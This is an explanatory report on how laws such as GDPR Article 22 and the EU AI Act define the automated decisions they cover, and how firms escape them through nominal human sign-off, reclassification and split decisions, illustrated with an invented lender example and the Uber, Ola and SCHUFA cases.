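# How AI laws define the automation they cover, and how those definitions are avoided

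## How a law decides which automation it covers

Laws on automated decision-making place duties on organisations that use software to decide things about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. The usual duties are to tell people about the software, explain its result, let them contest that result before a human, and check the system for error and discrimination. The European Union has two main laws of this kind, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024. Quebec has Law 25, a reform of its privacy legislation, and Canada's federal government has a directive that binds its own departments. Each of these laws applies only to systems or decisions that fit its definition, so whether organisations carry out the duties depends in large part on how they read that definition.

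A lender's software might score a car loan application, find the score below the cut-off and mark the application for refusal. A clerk then clicks "confirm" and moves on to the next file, and the applicant receives a letter of refusal. If the law gives the applicant a right to an explanation only when a machine alone made the decision, the lender can say that a person decided, and the applicant can reply that the clerk added nothing. The answer depends on the statute's wording and on facts about the clerk's work that the applicant cannot see.

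Those few words are a trigger definition: the part of a law that settles whether its duties cover a given system or decision.

### What a trigger definition can test

A trigger can depend on the kind of technology. The AI Act, for example, applies to a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A lender's statistical model that learned from past loans fits this definition more clearly than a fixed table of income limits written by staff. A degree-of-automation trigger depends on the machine's share in the decision, as in the GDPR's phrase "based solely on automated processing". The clerk's click matters most under this type. Other triggers depend on the stakes for the person, which are higher for a loan refusal than for the layout of a web page. A purpose trigger depends on the system's intended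 use, such as hiring or credit, regardless of who takes the last step.

Most laws combine several of these tests. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which adapts an analysis by Mendoza and Bygrave, divides Article 22 of the GDPR into four conditions: there is a decision, it rests solely on the processing in question, that processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for the person. All four must hold, so an organisation can avoid the article by changing whichever one costs least to change. The lender cannot make a refusal unimportant to the applicant, and a new scoring method would be expensive, but adding a clerk to the process would be cheap. Under a purpose trigger, the clerk would not help, because the system would still serve to assess credit. The lender would have to change how it describes the system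 instead.

When a law applies only above a certain degree of automation, many systems fall outside it without any effort to avoid it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the GDPR's prohibition. A small number of covered systems therefore does not prove avoidance.

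### Who applies the definition first

The regulated organisation usually decides for itself whether a law covers its decision process, which this report calls self-classification. For example, no official inspects a lender's software before the lender starts refusing applicants. The lender's lawyers or compliance staff read the statute and a description of the process, often written by the product team, and decide whether the law applies. If they conclude that it does not, they may not have to file anything. A regulator or court may consider the question years later, typically because somebody complained. But an applicant who received an ordinary refusal letter has little reason to suspect that a clerk spent only seconds on the file.

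### What the click saves

Some invented figures illustrate the size of the incentive. Suppose the lender decides 20,000 applications a year, full compliance would cost it €300,000 a year, and an hour of staff time costs €40. The compliance figure is of a plausible order of magnitude, because *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for making some systems comply with the AI Act. The lender then has three choices.

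| Choice (all figures invented) | Staff time per case | Cost per case | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the software decide and carry out the law's duties | none | €15.00 | €300,000 |
| Have staff review each case properly | 15 minutes | €10.00 | €200,000 |
| Have staff click "confirm" | 20 seconds | €0.22 | about €4,400 |

Reviewing 20,000 cases takes 5,000 hours at fifteen minutes each and about 111 hours at twenty seconds each. With proper fifteen-minute reviews, the lender legitimately falls outside a law triggered by the degree of automation, and spends €100,000 less than it would on compliance. Having reviewers click through each case in twenty seconds saves far more, but a regulator may still treat the decisions as automated and fine the lender.

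Let *p* be the chance in any year that the regulator detects the practice, and *F* the fine that follows. The click then costs an average of €4,444 + *pF* a year. Proper review costs €200,000 a year, so the click remains the cheapest choice as long as the expected penalty, *pF*, is below €195,556. For proper review to be cheaper, the fine has to exceed about €3.9 million if the chance of detection is 5%, or about €19.6 million if it is 1%.

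A large lender saves more by clicking than a small one, up to a ceiling set by the cost of compliance. If compliance costs €300,000 a year however many applications come in, and proper review costs €10 per application, compliance is cheaper than proper review above 30,000 applications a year. Above that volume, the cost of the click should be compared with the cost of compliance. At 40,000 applications the click costs about €8,900, so the expected penalty has to exceed about €291,100 to make clicking more expensive than complying.

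This calculation leaves out several factors. Careful reviewers may approve good customers whom the software wrongly refused, and those customers bring in money. Some managers will also obey a law because it is the law. But a lender with a plausible legal argument that the click counts as a human decision may expect a fine close to zero, whatever maximum the statute allows.

### Routes out of the definition

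The click is a nominal human sign-off, in which a person formally approves the machine's output without really assessing the case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a causal analysis of human roles in AI systems, distinguishes a person who must endorse an output before it takes effect from one who watches and can step in. The lender's clerk is the first kind, because no refusal goes out until somebody clicks, and under this analysis that is true "however routine" the endorsement is. The sign-off can therefore look convincing on paper, since a diagram of the process will accurately show a person at the decisive point but not whether that person read the file.

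A law can encourage firms to claim that humans are involved in their systems. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which left out systems in which a human played a role. This gave firms a reason to say that a system had a "human in the loop" without giving further details. Yew and colleagues suggest that firms could add "human veneers" to their systems to argue that they lack the autonomy that the AI Act's definition requires. They compare this to an argument about medical devices in the United States, where technology can sometimes fall outside the rules if a professional reviews its output. Human involvement does not always exempt a system, however. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, reviewed case law on Article 22 of the GDPR and found that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include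 human involvement.

Reclassification means describing or redesigning a system so that it falls in a category with fewer duties. The lender might rename its scoring model a file-sorting aid, or have it display a red band instead of the word "refuse", while its clerks still refuse every red file. Yew and colleagues describe how, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain crops with similar qualities that were technically not "genetically modified".

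An organisation can also split a decision among several systems, stages or firms so that no part meets the definition. For example, a company that calculates credit scores can say that it decides nothing, while the lender that follows the scores says that its own staff decide. A lender can also do this alone, by having software drop every application below a cut-off as "not eligible for assessment" before staff carefully review the rest. The lender's records then show that a person made every decision, because they don't count the dropped applications as decisions.

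Laws also often exclude systems that were already in use on a certain date, or that an organisation is still testing. A lender can use these exclusions by keeping old software going for years with small updates, or by continuing to call a system a pilot while it handles thousands of real applications. Yew and colleagues cite a similar case from whaling, in which Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

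Their argument relies heavily on these precedents because they have so far found little documentation of firms avoiding the AI Act in such ways. They offer a reasoned forecast of how a firm could avoid the Act to save money, but they do not estimate how many firms will do so.

### Real and nominal changes of practice

Changing a process so that a definition no longer covers it is not always avoidance. Suppose the lender responds to the law by hiring experienced loan officers, giving them the whole file and fifteen minutes for each case, and letting them overrule the score. This is meaningful human involvement, meaning review by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The lender no longer owes the duties, but the applicant now has what legislators may well have wanted. If a reviewer only clicks through each case in twenty seconds, the lender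 is in the same legal position as long as nobody challenges it, but the applicant doesn't benefit.

*Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses a rule's purpose to judge whether people who change their conduct to escape a penalty have simply been deterred or whether the law has failed. The law has failed if the new conduct conflicts with the rule's purpose as much as the old conduct did. Yew and colleagues use a similar test for what they call "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The conduct must follow the letter of the law, go against its intent and make economic sense for the firm.

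This is hard to apply to the lender for two reasons. First, proper review and the click can leave the same record (a name, a time and the word "confirmed"), so an outsider needs other facts to tell them apart. Second, a genuine change can still fail to serve the law's purpose. The seed producers did change their technique, with some effort, but if the risk lay in the resulting plants, the change did little to reduce it. One therefore also has to know which harm the trigger was meant to catch, and statutes are often vague about this. A brief human check that catches the worst errors may partly serve a "solely automated" rule if the aim is accuracy, but not if the aim is for a person to hear the applicant's case.

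### Creative compliance

Researchers on tax and company law described this kind of avoidance well before anyone applied the idea to software. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four responses to a legal demand. People may comply willingly, comply while complaining, or break the law. Those with the resources may instead have lawyers repackage what they do so that it arguably falls outside the rule. McBarnet calls this creative compliance, and people who use it, unlike those who simply break the law, can defend what they do as legal.

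Her best-known example comes from work with Christopher Whelan on company accounts. British law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Companies avoided both tests with one structure. Company A took the ordinary shares, exactly 50% of the capital, and its bank took the other 50% as preference shares. Each appointed half of the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A therefore won every vote without owning more than half the shares or controlling who sat on the board. The debts of this "orphan subsidiary" could then stay out of A's accounts.

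The lender's clerk resembles the bank's directors, who were present in the required number but could not change the outcome. McBarnet argues that precise definitions and thresholds make such schemes easier, because readers can see exactly what to alter. She also stresses that a scheme's legality is only a claim until a court rules on it, and that the claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. Even if a court rejects the claim, having made it protects the firm from the stigma and sanctions that attach to simple law-breaking. In the lender's calculation, creative compliance therefore lowers both the chance of a penalty and its size.

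McBarnet attributes avoidance both to drafting and to an attitude that treats law as material to work on. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) documents this attitude in interviews with bankers and their lawyers before the financial crisis. One lawyer described how traders find out what the market wants, then consult the pricing models, and then ask what legal hurdles stand in the way. McBarnet concludes that each new regulatory strategy will prompt a new way of circumventing it. Her interviewees worked for large, well-advised businesses, so this conclusion is more likely to hold for a bank than for a small employer that bought its hiring software from a catalogue.

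### French firms with 49 employees

Interviews can reveal motives but not how common the behaviour is. Data on French firms give some indication. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below the threshold and a sharp drop at 50. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, against 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. From the whole size distribution, the researchers estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

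In their view, the firms really did stay small. They thought outright misreporting was unlikely, because workers are hard to hide and France employed about 2,190 inspectors. They also considered that a firm might split itself into two companies of 25, but the drop at 50 appeared among stand-alone firms as well as members of larger groups, so splitting could not explain all of it.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) re-examined the misreporting explanation in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. Employers report their own headcount in tax returns. The researchers recalculated each firm's headcount from its employees' individual social security records, using the tax form's definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 actual employees were suddenly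 more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought their declared headcount to 49.

The disagreement is not fully settled. Garicano and colleagues had found a fainter break at 50 in a year-end headcount from the same social security source, and they cited a rise in investment per worker around the threshold as a sign of real adjustment. If they divided investment by the declared headcount, that rise fits either account, because a firm that employs 52 people and declares 49 will seem to invest more per worker. The rebuilt figures are stronger evidence, since they match the tax definition and employers cannot easily manipulate them. They suggest that much of the apparent change in firm size came from how firms reported their headcount.

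Askenazy and colleagues then checked whether firms took on the duties according to their declared headcount or their real workforce. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% where the declared headcount passed 49. It hardly moved where the real full-time-equivalent workforce passed 49, although that is the test in the labour code. Inspectors had little interest in the headcount on the tax return because an error in it brought no tax penalty. In most cases it was also the only public figure for a firm's size, so a trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council had to rely on it. Similarly, an applicant whom a lender has refused usually has to rely on the lender's own account of its process.

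## GDPR Article 22 and the Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber and its competitor Ola brought cases in the Amsterdam courts. Uber had shut four drivers out of its app for fraud and maintained that its employees, not its software, had made the decisions, which the drivers disputed. The district court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers. Both courts applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which is triggered by the degree of automation and covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

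### The wording of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), the Future of Privacy Forum's review of more than 70 cases, explains how authorities interpret each part of this provision.

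A decision is a resolution about a particular person that is formal enough to be distinct from the steps that prepare or support it. Software marking a driver as a possible fraudster may only be preparation, but closing the driver's account is clearly a decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since made this boundary less clear in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. A decision is based "solely" on automated processing if no person has a meaningful part in it. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

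Article 22(2) permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own. Article 22(4) adds stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as data about health.

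Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) bans the automated decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. If people have to object, a company can automate these decisions until somebody complains, and people who don't know that software is making the decisions won't complain. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 that the article is a ban. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) says that the SCHUFA judgment settled the disagreement in the authorities' favour, so an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it starts making such decisions.

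### "Solely" since 1995

The word "solely" was already in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. Article 15 followed a French law of 1978, whose drafters were concerned about computers that assess human behaviour. Article 15 applied only to processing intended to evaluate personal aspects of someone. In 1998, France's Cour de Cassation considered a criminal case in which investigators had used a computer to compare a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. The court held that Article 15 did not apply, because the comparison did not define the defendant's profile or personality.

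Authorities seldom enforced the 1995 Data Protection Directive's rule on automated decisions. The GDPR extended the rule to automated decisions that involve no profiling and added consent as an exception, but the rule still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

Taken literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would exclude any process in which a person handles the file, including a lender's clerk who clicks "confirm". The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018, known as WP251. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.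 A decision is still solely automated if employees routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, but not if a person reviews the machine's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

In principle, this test excludes nominal human sign-off. A regulator can establish a reviewer's authority from a job description and their competence from training records, but it is harder to establish whether the reviewer influenced a particular result. The two Amsterdam courts disagreed on what evidence of that influence is sufficient.

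### Uber's software and the team in Kraków

Uber looked for fraud with software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati. Cases the software flagged went to Uber's operational risk team in Kraków. Uber's protocols required the team to examine other facts and circumstances to confirm or rule out fraud. Two employees then had to agree before Uber permanently closed the driver's account.

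If the team followed these protocols, it gave each case the kind of review that WP251 requires. De Clercq, another law firm, reports that the district court relied on Uber's explanation when it found "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the drivers' claim.

On appeal, the judges wanted to know what the employees had actually done, but Uber did not explain how human involvement had influenced the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4. The judges also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or given them another chance to put their side, and the messages that closed their accounts contained no details of the alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

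The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The decisions about these three drivers were therefore solely automated, and Uber had infringed Article 22. The quotation comes from Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer.

Driver 3 lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

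The two courts therefore applied much the same test but differed over what counted as proof. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that employees had followed it and that it had made a difference. The second approach demands more of companies but is more realistic, because only the company has the records. A driver cannot find out whether two people in Kraków spent an hour or ten seconds on the file. The Court of Appeal found only that Uber could have shown what they did and failed to, so the judgment does not prove that they rushed.

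Contact with the driver is an imperfect measure of human review. An employee could reach a sound conclusion by studying the trip records carefully, without calling anyone, and a company that has read the judgment could add a short call before every dismissal and change nothing else. In fraud cases, though, the driver's explanation is often the most useful information the software lacks. For example, a driver who took a long detour may have been avoiding a closed road. The override rate, which is the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the software's output, would be more direct evidence of their influence, although a low rate can also mean that the software is usually right.

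Uber also refused to explain the software's logic, because it feared that fraudsters and competitors would exploit the information. The Court of Appeal did not accept that this justified withholding everything, and it rejected the same trade-secret argument from Ola. Uber then failed to comply fully. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The drivers' union ADCU reports these figures in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

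### Fines, ride allocation and temporary blocks

A company can also escape Article 22 by showing that a decision does not affect the person enough. Ola failed to show this in 2021. Its software made deductions from drivers' fares and imposed fines based on data about their performance, and the district court found that these penalties affected the drivers' contractual rights and influenced their behaviour. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main assessment criteria and their role, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The 2023 appeal also covered Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary.

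The district court was more lenient with two of Uber's practices. Uber's software blocked drivers flagged for possible fraud until they contacted the company, and it matched drivers with passengers by location and traffic. The court did not think either practice had the lasting or serious effects that Article 22 requires, and it found that the drivers had not proved that missing a match had more than a trivial effect on them.

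Italy's data protection authority took a broader view of similar systems at the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho. It found that ranking significantly affects riders if a low rank limits their chances of earning. Mike tries to reconcile such decisions by distinguishing a single missed transaction, which he places below the threshold, from a flag, lower rank or sanction that changes someone's standing in the system and hence their future access to work. This distinction helps in clear cases, but a driver who misses one ride because of a low rating suffers both kinds of harm, so the outcome depends largely on whether a court considers the missed ride or the rating.

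A company could also use temporary blocks to split a decision in two. The software stops a driver from working today, and employees decide next week whether the driver may return. If the block is too brief to count as a significant effect and the later decision involves a person, Article 22 covers neither, although the driver has lost a week's income.

### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority took a different view of temporary blocks. It investigated Uber after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, Uber's software had temporarily closed some accounts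 on suspicion of fraud and had closed others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. It also considered that they affected drivers significantly, because a blocked driver cannot earn through the app.

Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, noting that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary blocks, deactivations for other reasons, and other years. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines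 Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The fine makes automating decisions without any human reviewer look much riskier for a large company. It is weaker evidence of the risk when a human nominally signs off, because the authority argued that nobody had intervened, while the Court of Appeal had to assess the involvement of people who had. The fine also came six years after the complaint, and drivers were without income in the meantime.

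Another case may test whether the daily running of the app falls under Article 22. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a summons, a Dutch foundation alleges that Uber's software unlawfully sets drivers' pay and allocates their rides without human involvement. In 2021 the drivers did not prove that ride allocation affected them enough, and the foundation has tried to supply that proof with an estimate by the economic consultancy Oxera. In Oxera's Dutch data, hourly earnings fell for 48% of drivers, and the average loss was €7,508 a year. The estimate is preliminary and the claimant paid for it, so a court may well reach a different figure.

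### Where human involvement was enough

Authorities have accepted human involvement in several other cases. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected decisions that accepted it and decisions that did not, including the four below.

| Case | What the software did | What people did | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun licences, District Court of The Hague | Scored a questionnaire about the applicant's suitability | The chief constable also weighed a background check and the applicant's own statements | No |
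| The dating app Grindr, Spanish regulator, 2022 | Signalled possible fraud, spam or breaches of the app's terms | Employees analysed the signals before removing content or blocking a user | No |
| Monitoring of online exams, Portuguese regulator, 2021 | Would have scored each student's likelihood of cheating | Teachers would have decided whether to investigate, without criteria for interpreting the score | Yes, in effect |
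| University admissions, French regulator, under the 1995 rule | Ranked applicants and directed the offers | University staff could not influence the offers | Yes |

The gun licence case is the most borderline. The court emphasised that a bad score did not inevitably lead to a refusal, and it was satisfied because the chief constable could depart from the score and had information that the questionnaire lacked. But after a bad score, the police refused the licence unless there were clear reasons to doubt it, so they followed the score by default. A strict reader of WP251 could ask how often they departed from it.

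Grindr's procedure looks very similar to Uber's, because at both companies software raised a signal and employees examined it before blocking anyone. The Spanish regulator accepted Grindr's explanation, as the Amsterdam district court had accepted Uber's. The regulator might have decided otherwise if it had asked for examples and figures, as the Court of Appeal did a year later. The outcome of such cases seems to depend partly on how much proof the authority demands, which companies cannot easily predict from the text of Article 22.

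The Portuguese regulator also required guidance for reviewers. The teachers had the authority to ignore the cheating score and the competence to judge an exam, but nobody had told them what a given score meant or when to disregard it. The regulator expected that, without this guidance, they would approve the software's suggestions as a rule. Guidance is easy to write and easy for an inspector to request. However, Uber had written protocols and still lost, so guidance alone does not prove that a review took place.

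### Safeguards that end when a person takes part

Article 22(3) gives people the right to human intervention only after a solely automated decision, so a brief human check before the decision can remove that right. Suppose the lender from the earlier example refuses two applicants. Its software refuses the first without human involvement, under the contract exception, and the lender must let her speak to a person, give her point of view and contest the result. For the second, a clerk confirms the software's refusal after a brief look at the file. If a court regards the clerk's check as meaningful, Article 22 gives the second applicant none of these rights.

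The rule is sensible in that someone whose case a competent person has already considered has less need of a second reviewer, and driver 3 at Uber had at least had an interview. But human involvement under Article 22 does not have to include a hearing, so a reviewer can read the whole file, consider other factors and decide without asking the applicant anything. Driver 3 also lost the claim to information about Uber's automated decision-making, because the court was not satisfied that Uber had been wrong to refuse it.

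The Spanish bank Caixabank profiled its clients, and its employees used the profiles when they set prices and granted credit. The bank asked clients for their consent and told them that they could obtain human intervention, express their views and contest decisions, all of which are part of the rules for solely automated decisions. But in January 2021 Spain's data protection authority decided that Article 22 did not apply because employees had exercised their own judgment, so clients could not rely on it for the rights the bank had announced.

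The authority still fined Caixabank €6 million, because the bank had not properly informed its clients about the profiling or obtained valid consent. Even when Article 22 doesn't apply, the rest of the GDPR requires organisations to have a lawful ground for using personal data, treat people fairly and tell them how their data is used. These duties can stop a bad system, but they don't guarantee that a refused applicant's case will be reconsidered.

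It is less clear whether an applicant can still demand an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to useful information about the logic of automated decisions. In a commentary on the Amsterdam appeals, Metikoš (2023) describes a continuing dispute over whether this right covers all automated decision-making or only the kind in Article 22. Mike reports that national courts have given different answers. On the narrower reading, a company that persuades a court that its human review is genuine can also refuse to explain the software that advised the reviewers. That would make it harder for an applicant to learn whether the reviewers had any influence, which is what the company's exemption depends on.

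### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22, and the EU is considering changes to the original. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The draft replaced the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It also made clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

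The second change matters more to the lender. At present an applicant can argue that automated refusals are not "necessary", because the lender could employ staff to decide. This gives the lender a reason to add a clerk to the process and claim to be outside Article 22. If the contract exception clearly covered automated lending, the lender could drop the clerk and offer the safeguards openly. Some applicants would gain a right to human intervention that they now lack. But the ban would be weaker, and the lender could still avoid the cost of the safeguards by using a nominal sign-off.

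National governments negotiate their response in the Council of the EU, led by the country that holds its presidency. An earlier compromise text dropped the Commission's amendment to Article 22. The next one restored it in a milder form, according to the presidency's note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This version kept the ban, the wording about a right and the three exceptions. It moved the clarification about contracts to recital 38, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not have the force of an article. It also kept the word "solely", so it would have left the trigger unchanged.

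The April text was a working draft, so its version of Article 22 may differ from what the governments agreed in their common position, which they adopted on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can start negotiating a final text only after that, and the 2016 wording still applies until they adopt one.

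## The SCHUFA judgment and credit scores used by someone else

In the Amsterdam cases, the company that ran the software also closed the drivers' accounts, but consumer credit often involves two companies. A credit agency calculates a score and sells it to a bank, which then refuses the loan. If the applicant asks for an explanation, the agency can reply that the bank made the decision, and the bank can reply that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. This splitting between firms can prevent the applicant from relying on Article 22 of the GDPR, even if neither firm set out to avoid it.

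The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations.

### A refused loan of €5,000

In July 2018 a woman known in the proceedings as OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which meant a "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused her, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. These details come from PPC Land, a digital marketing news site.

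OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said it only supplied information to its contractual partners, who made the decisions.

A similar argument had succeeded in 2014, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that people had no right of access to the workings of a credit score, partly because a person made the final decision. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) mentions that ruling, which predates the GDPR. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating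 the score was already an automated decision.

### How the Court reasoned

The Court first asked whether a score can be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the word is broad enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

The Court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph. It treated this condition as met because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question described it as automated. The Court looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score and was no longer examining the bank's decision, so it did not matter whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's file.

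The last condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, depended on how the bank used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The Court held that a score with this much influence significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank, not SCHUFA, refuses the loan.

The Court then considered a narrower reading, in which the score is only preparation and the bank's refusal is the only decision. It saw "a risk of circumventing Article 22" in this reading. The agency wouldn't have to give the applicant an explanation, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to give her one, but generally couldn't because it lacks the information.

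Under the judgment, an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored. The GDPR then prohibits the scoring unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The Wiesbaden court thought only section 31 of Germany's data protection act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. It doubted that this was enough, because section 31 regulated how firms used scores and not how agencies calculated them.

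The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. The judgment also refers to a score's "determining role", and the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), uses only that phrase. A bank could draw strongly on a score that does not determine the outcome, so a case can depend on which wording is applied.

Mike reads the judgment as covering scores that a person nominally reviews afterwards. The Court did not discuss such reviewers, but this reading follows from its test. If the lender's clerk confirms a refusal whenever an outside agency's score is low, the lender still draws strongly on that score, so the agency's scoring remains within Article 22.

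### "Only one factor"

Under this test, a bank and an agency have a reason to say that the score is only one factor among several. SCHUFA made this argument immediately. According to Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology site, SCHUFA board member Ole Schröder said that the great majority of customers could keep using its scores without changing their processes. The company said that the score mattered to its customers but was usually not the only decisive factor in whether they agreed to a contract.

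That does not answer the Court's question, which was about strong reliance, not exclusive reliance. The two can differ widely, as some invented figures show. Suppose the lender from the earlier example buys a score for each of its 20,000 applications and also checks income and existing debts.

| Score (all figures invented) | Applications | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |
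| Above the cut-off | 18,000 | 4,500 | 25% |
| Total | 20,000 | 6,440 | 32% |

An applicant with a low score has almost no chance of getting a loan, even though the lender can truthfully say that about 70% of the people it refused had an acceptable score and that nobody gets a loan because of a score alone. The Wiesbaden court's finding about "almost all cases" concerned applicants with low scores, so the relevant figure is the refusal rate below the cut-off.

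Lawyers have advised lenders on how to stay outside the test. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, an article on a legal blog about payments, warns that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22. It recommends that lenders document how much weight they give the score and other criteria. To avoid giving the score a "determining role", it says, lenders should be able to show that they assess each application as a whole and that the score plays only a supporting part, possibly with documented human involvement.

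A lender can follow this advice by giving income and savings more weight, which would help applicants such as OQ, or by leaving its cut-off unchanged and adding a form that lists the other factors. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth that more than 85 companies help to fund, gives similar advice. It suggests that firms can distinguish themselves from the SCHUFA case by giving outside scores only "moderate weight". It also concedes that it is not uncommon for financial institutions to initially refuse a loan solely because of a low score.

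The think tank adds that buying scores from several agencies greatly reduces the role of each one. If a bank averages three scores, for example, each agency can say that the bank did not rely strongly on its score. But agencies that use similar data will often rate the same person badly, so the applicant may be no better off.

### Proof of reliance in the German courts

German courts have disagreed about who must prove that a score was decisive. PayTechLaw describes three regional court rulings in favour of consumers. The Bayreuth court presumed that SCHUFA's scores have a determining influence, because the company holds a central position and firms pay for the scores. SCHUFA had to rebut this presumption and failed, and the court awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. The Bamberg court also inferred that the score played a decisive role, partly from banks' letters, and awarded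 €1,000. For the Leipzig court, an abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three rulings.

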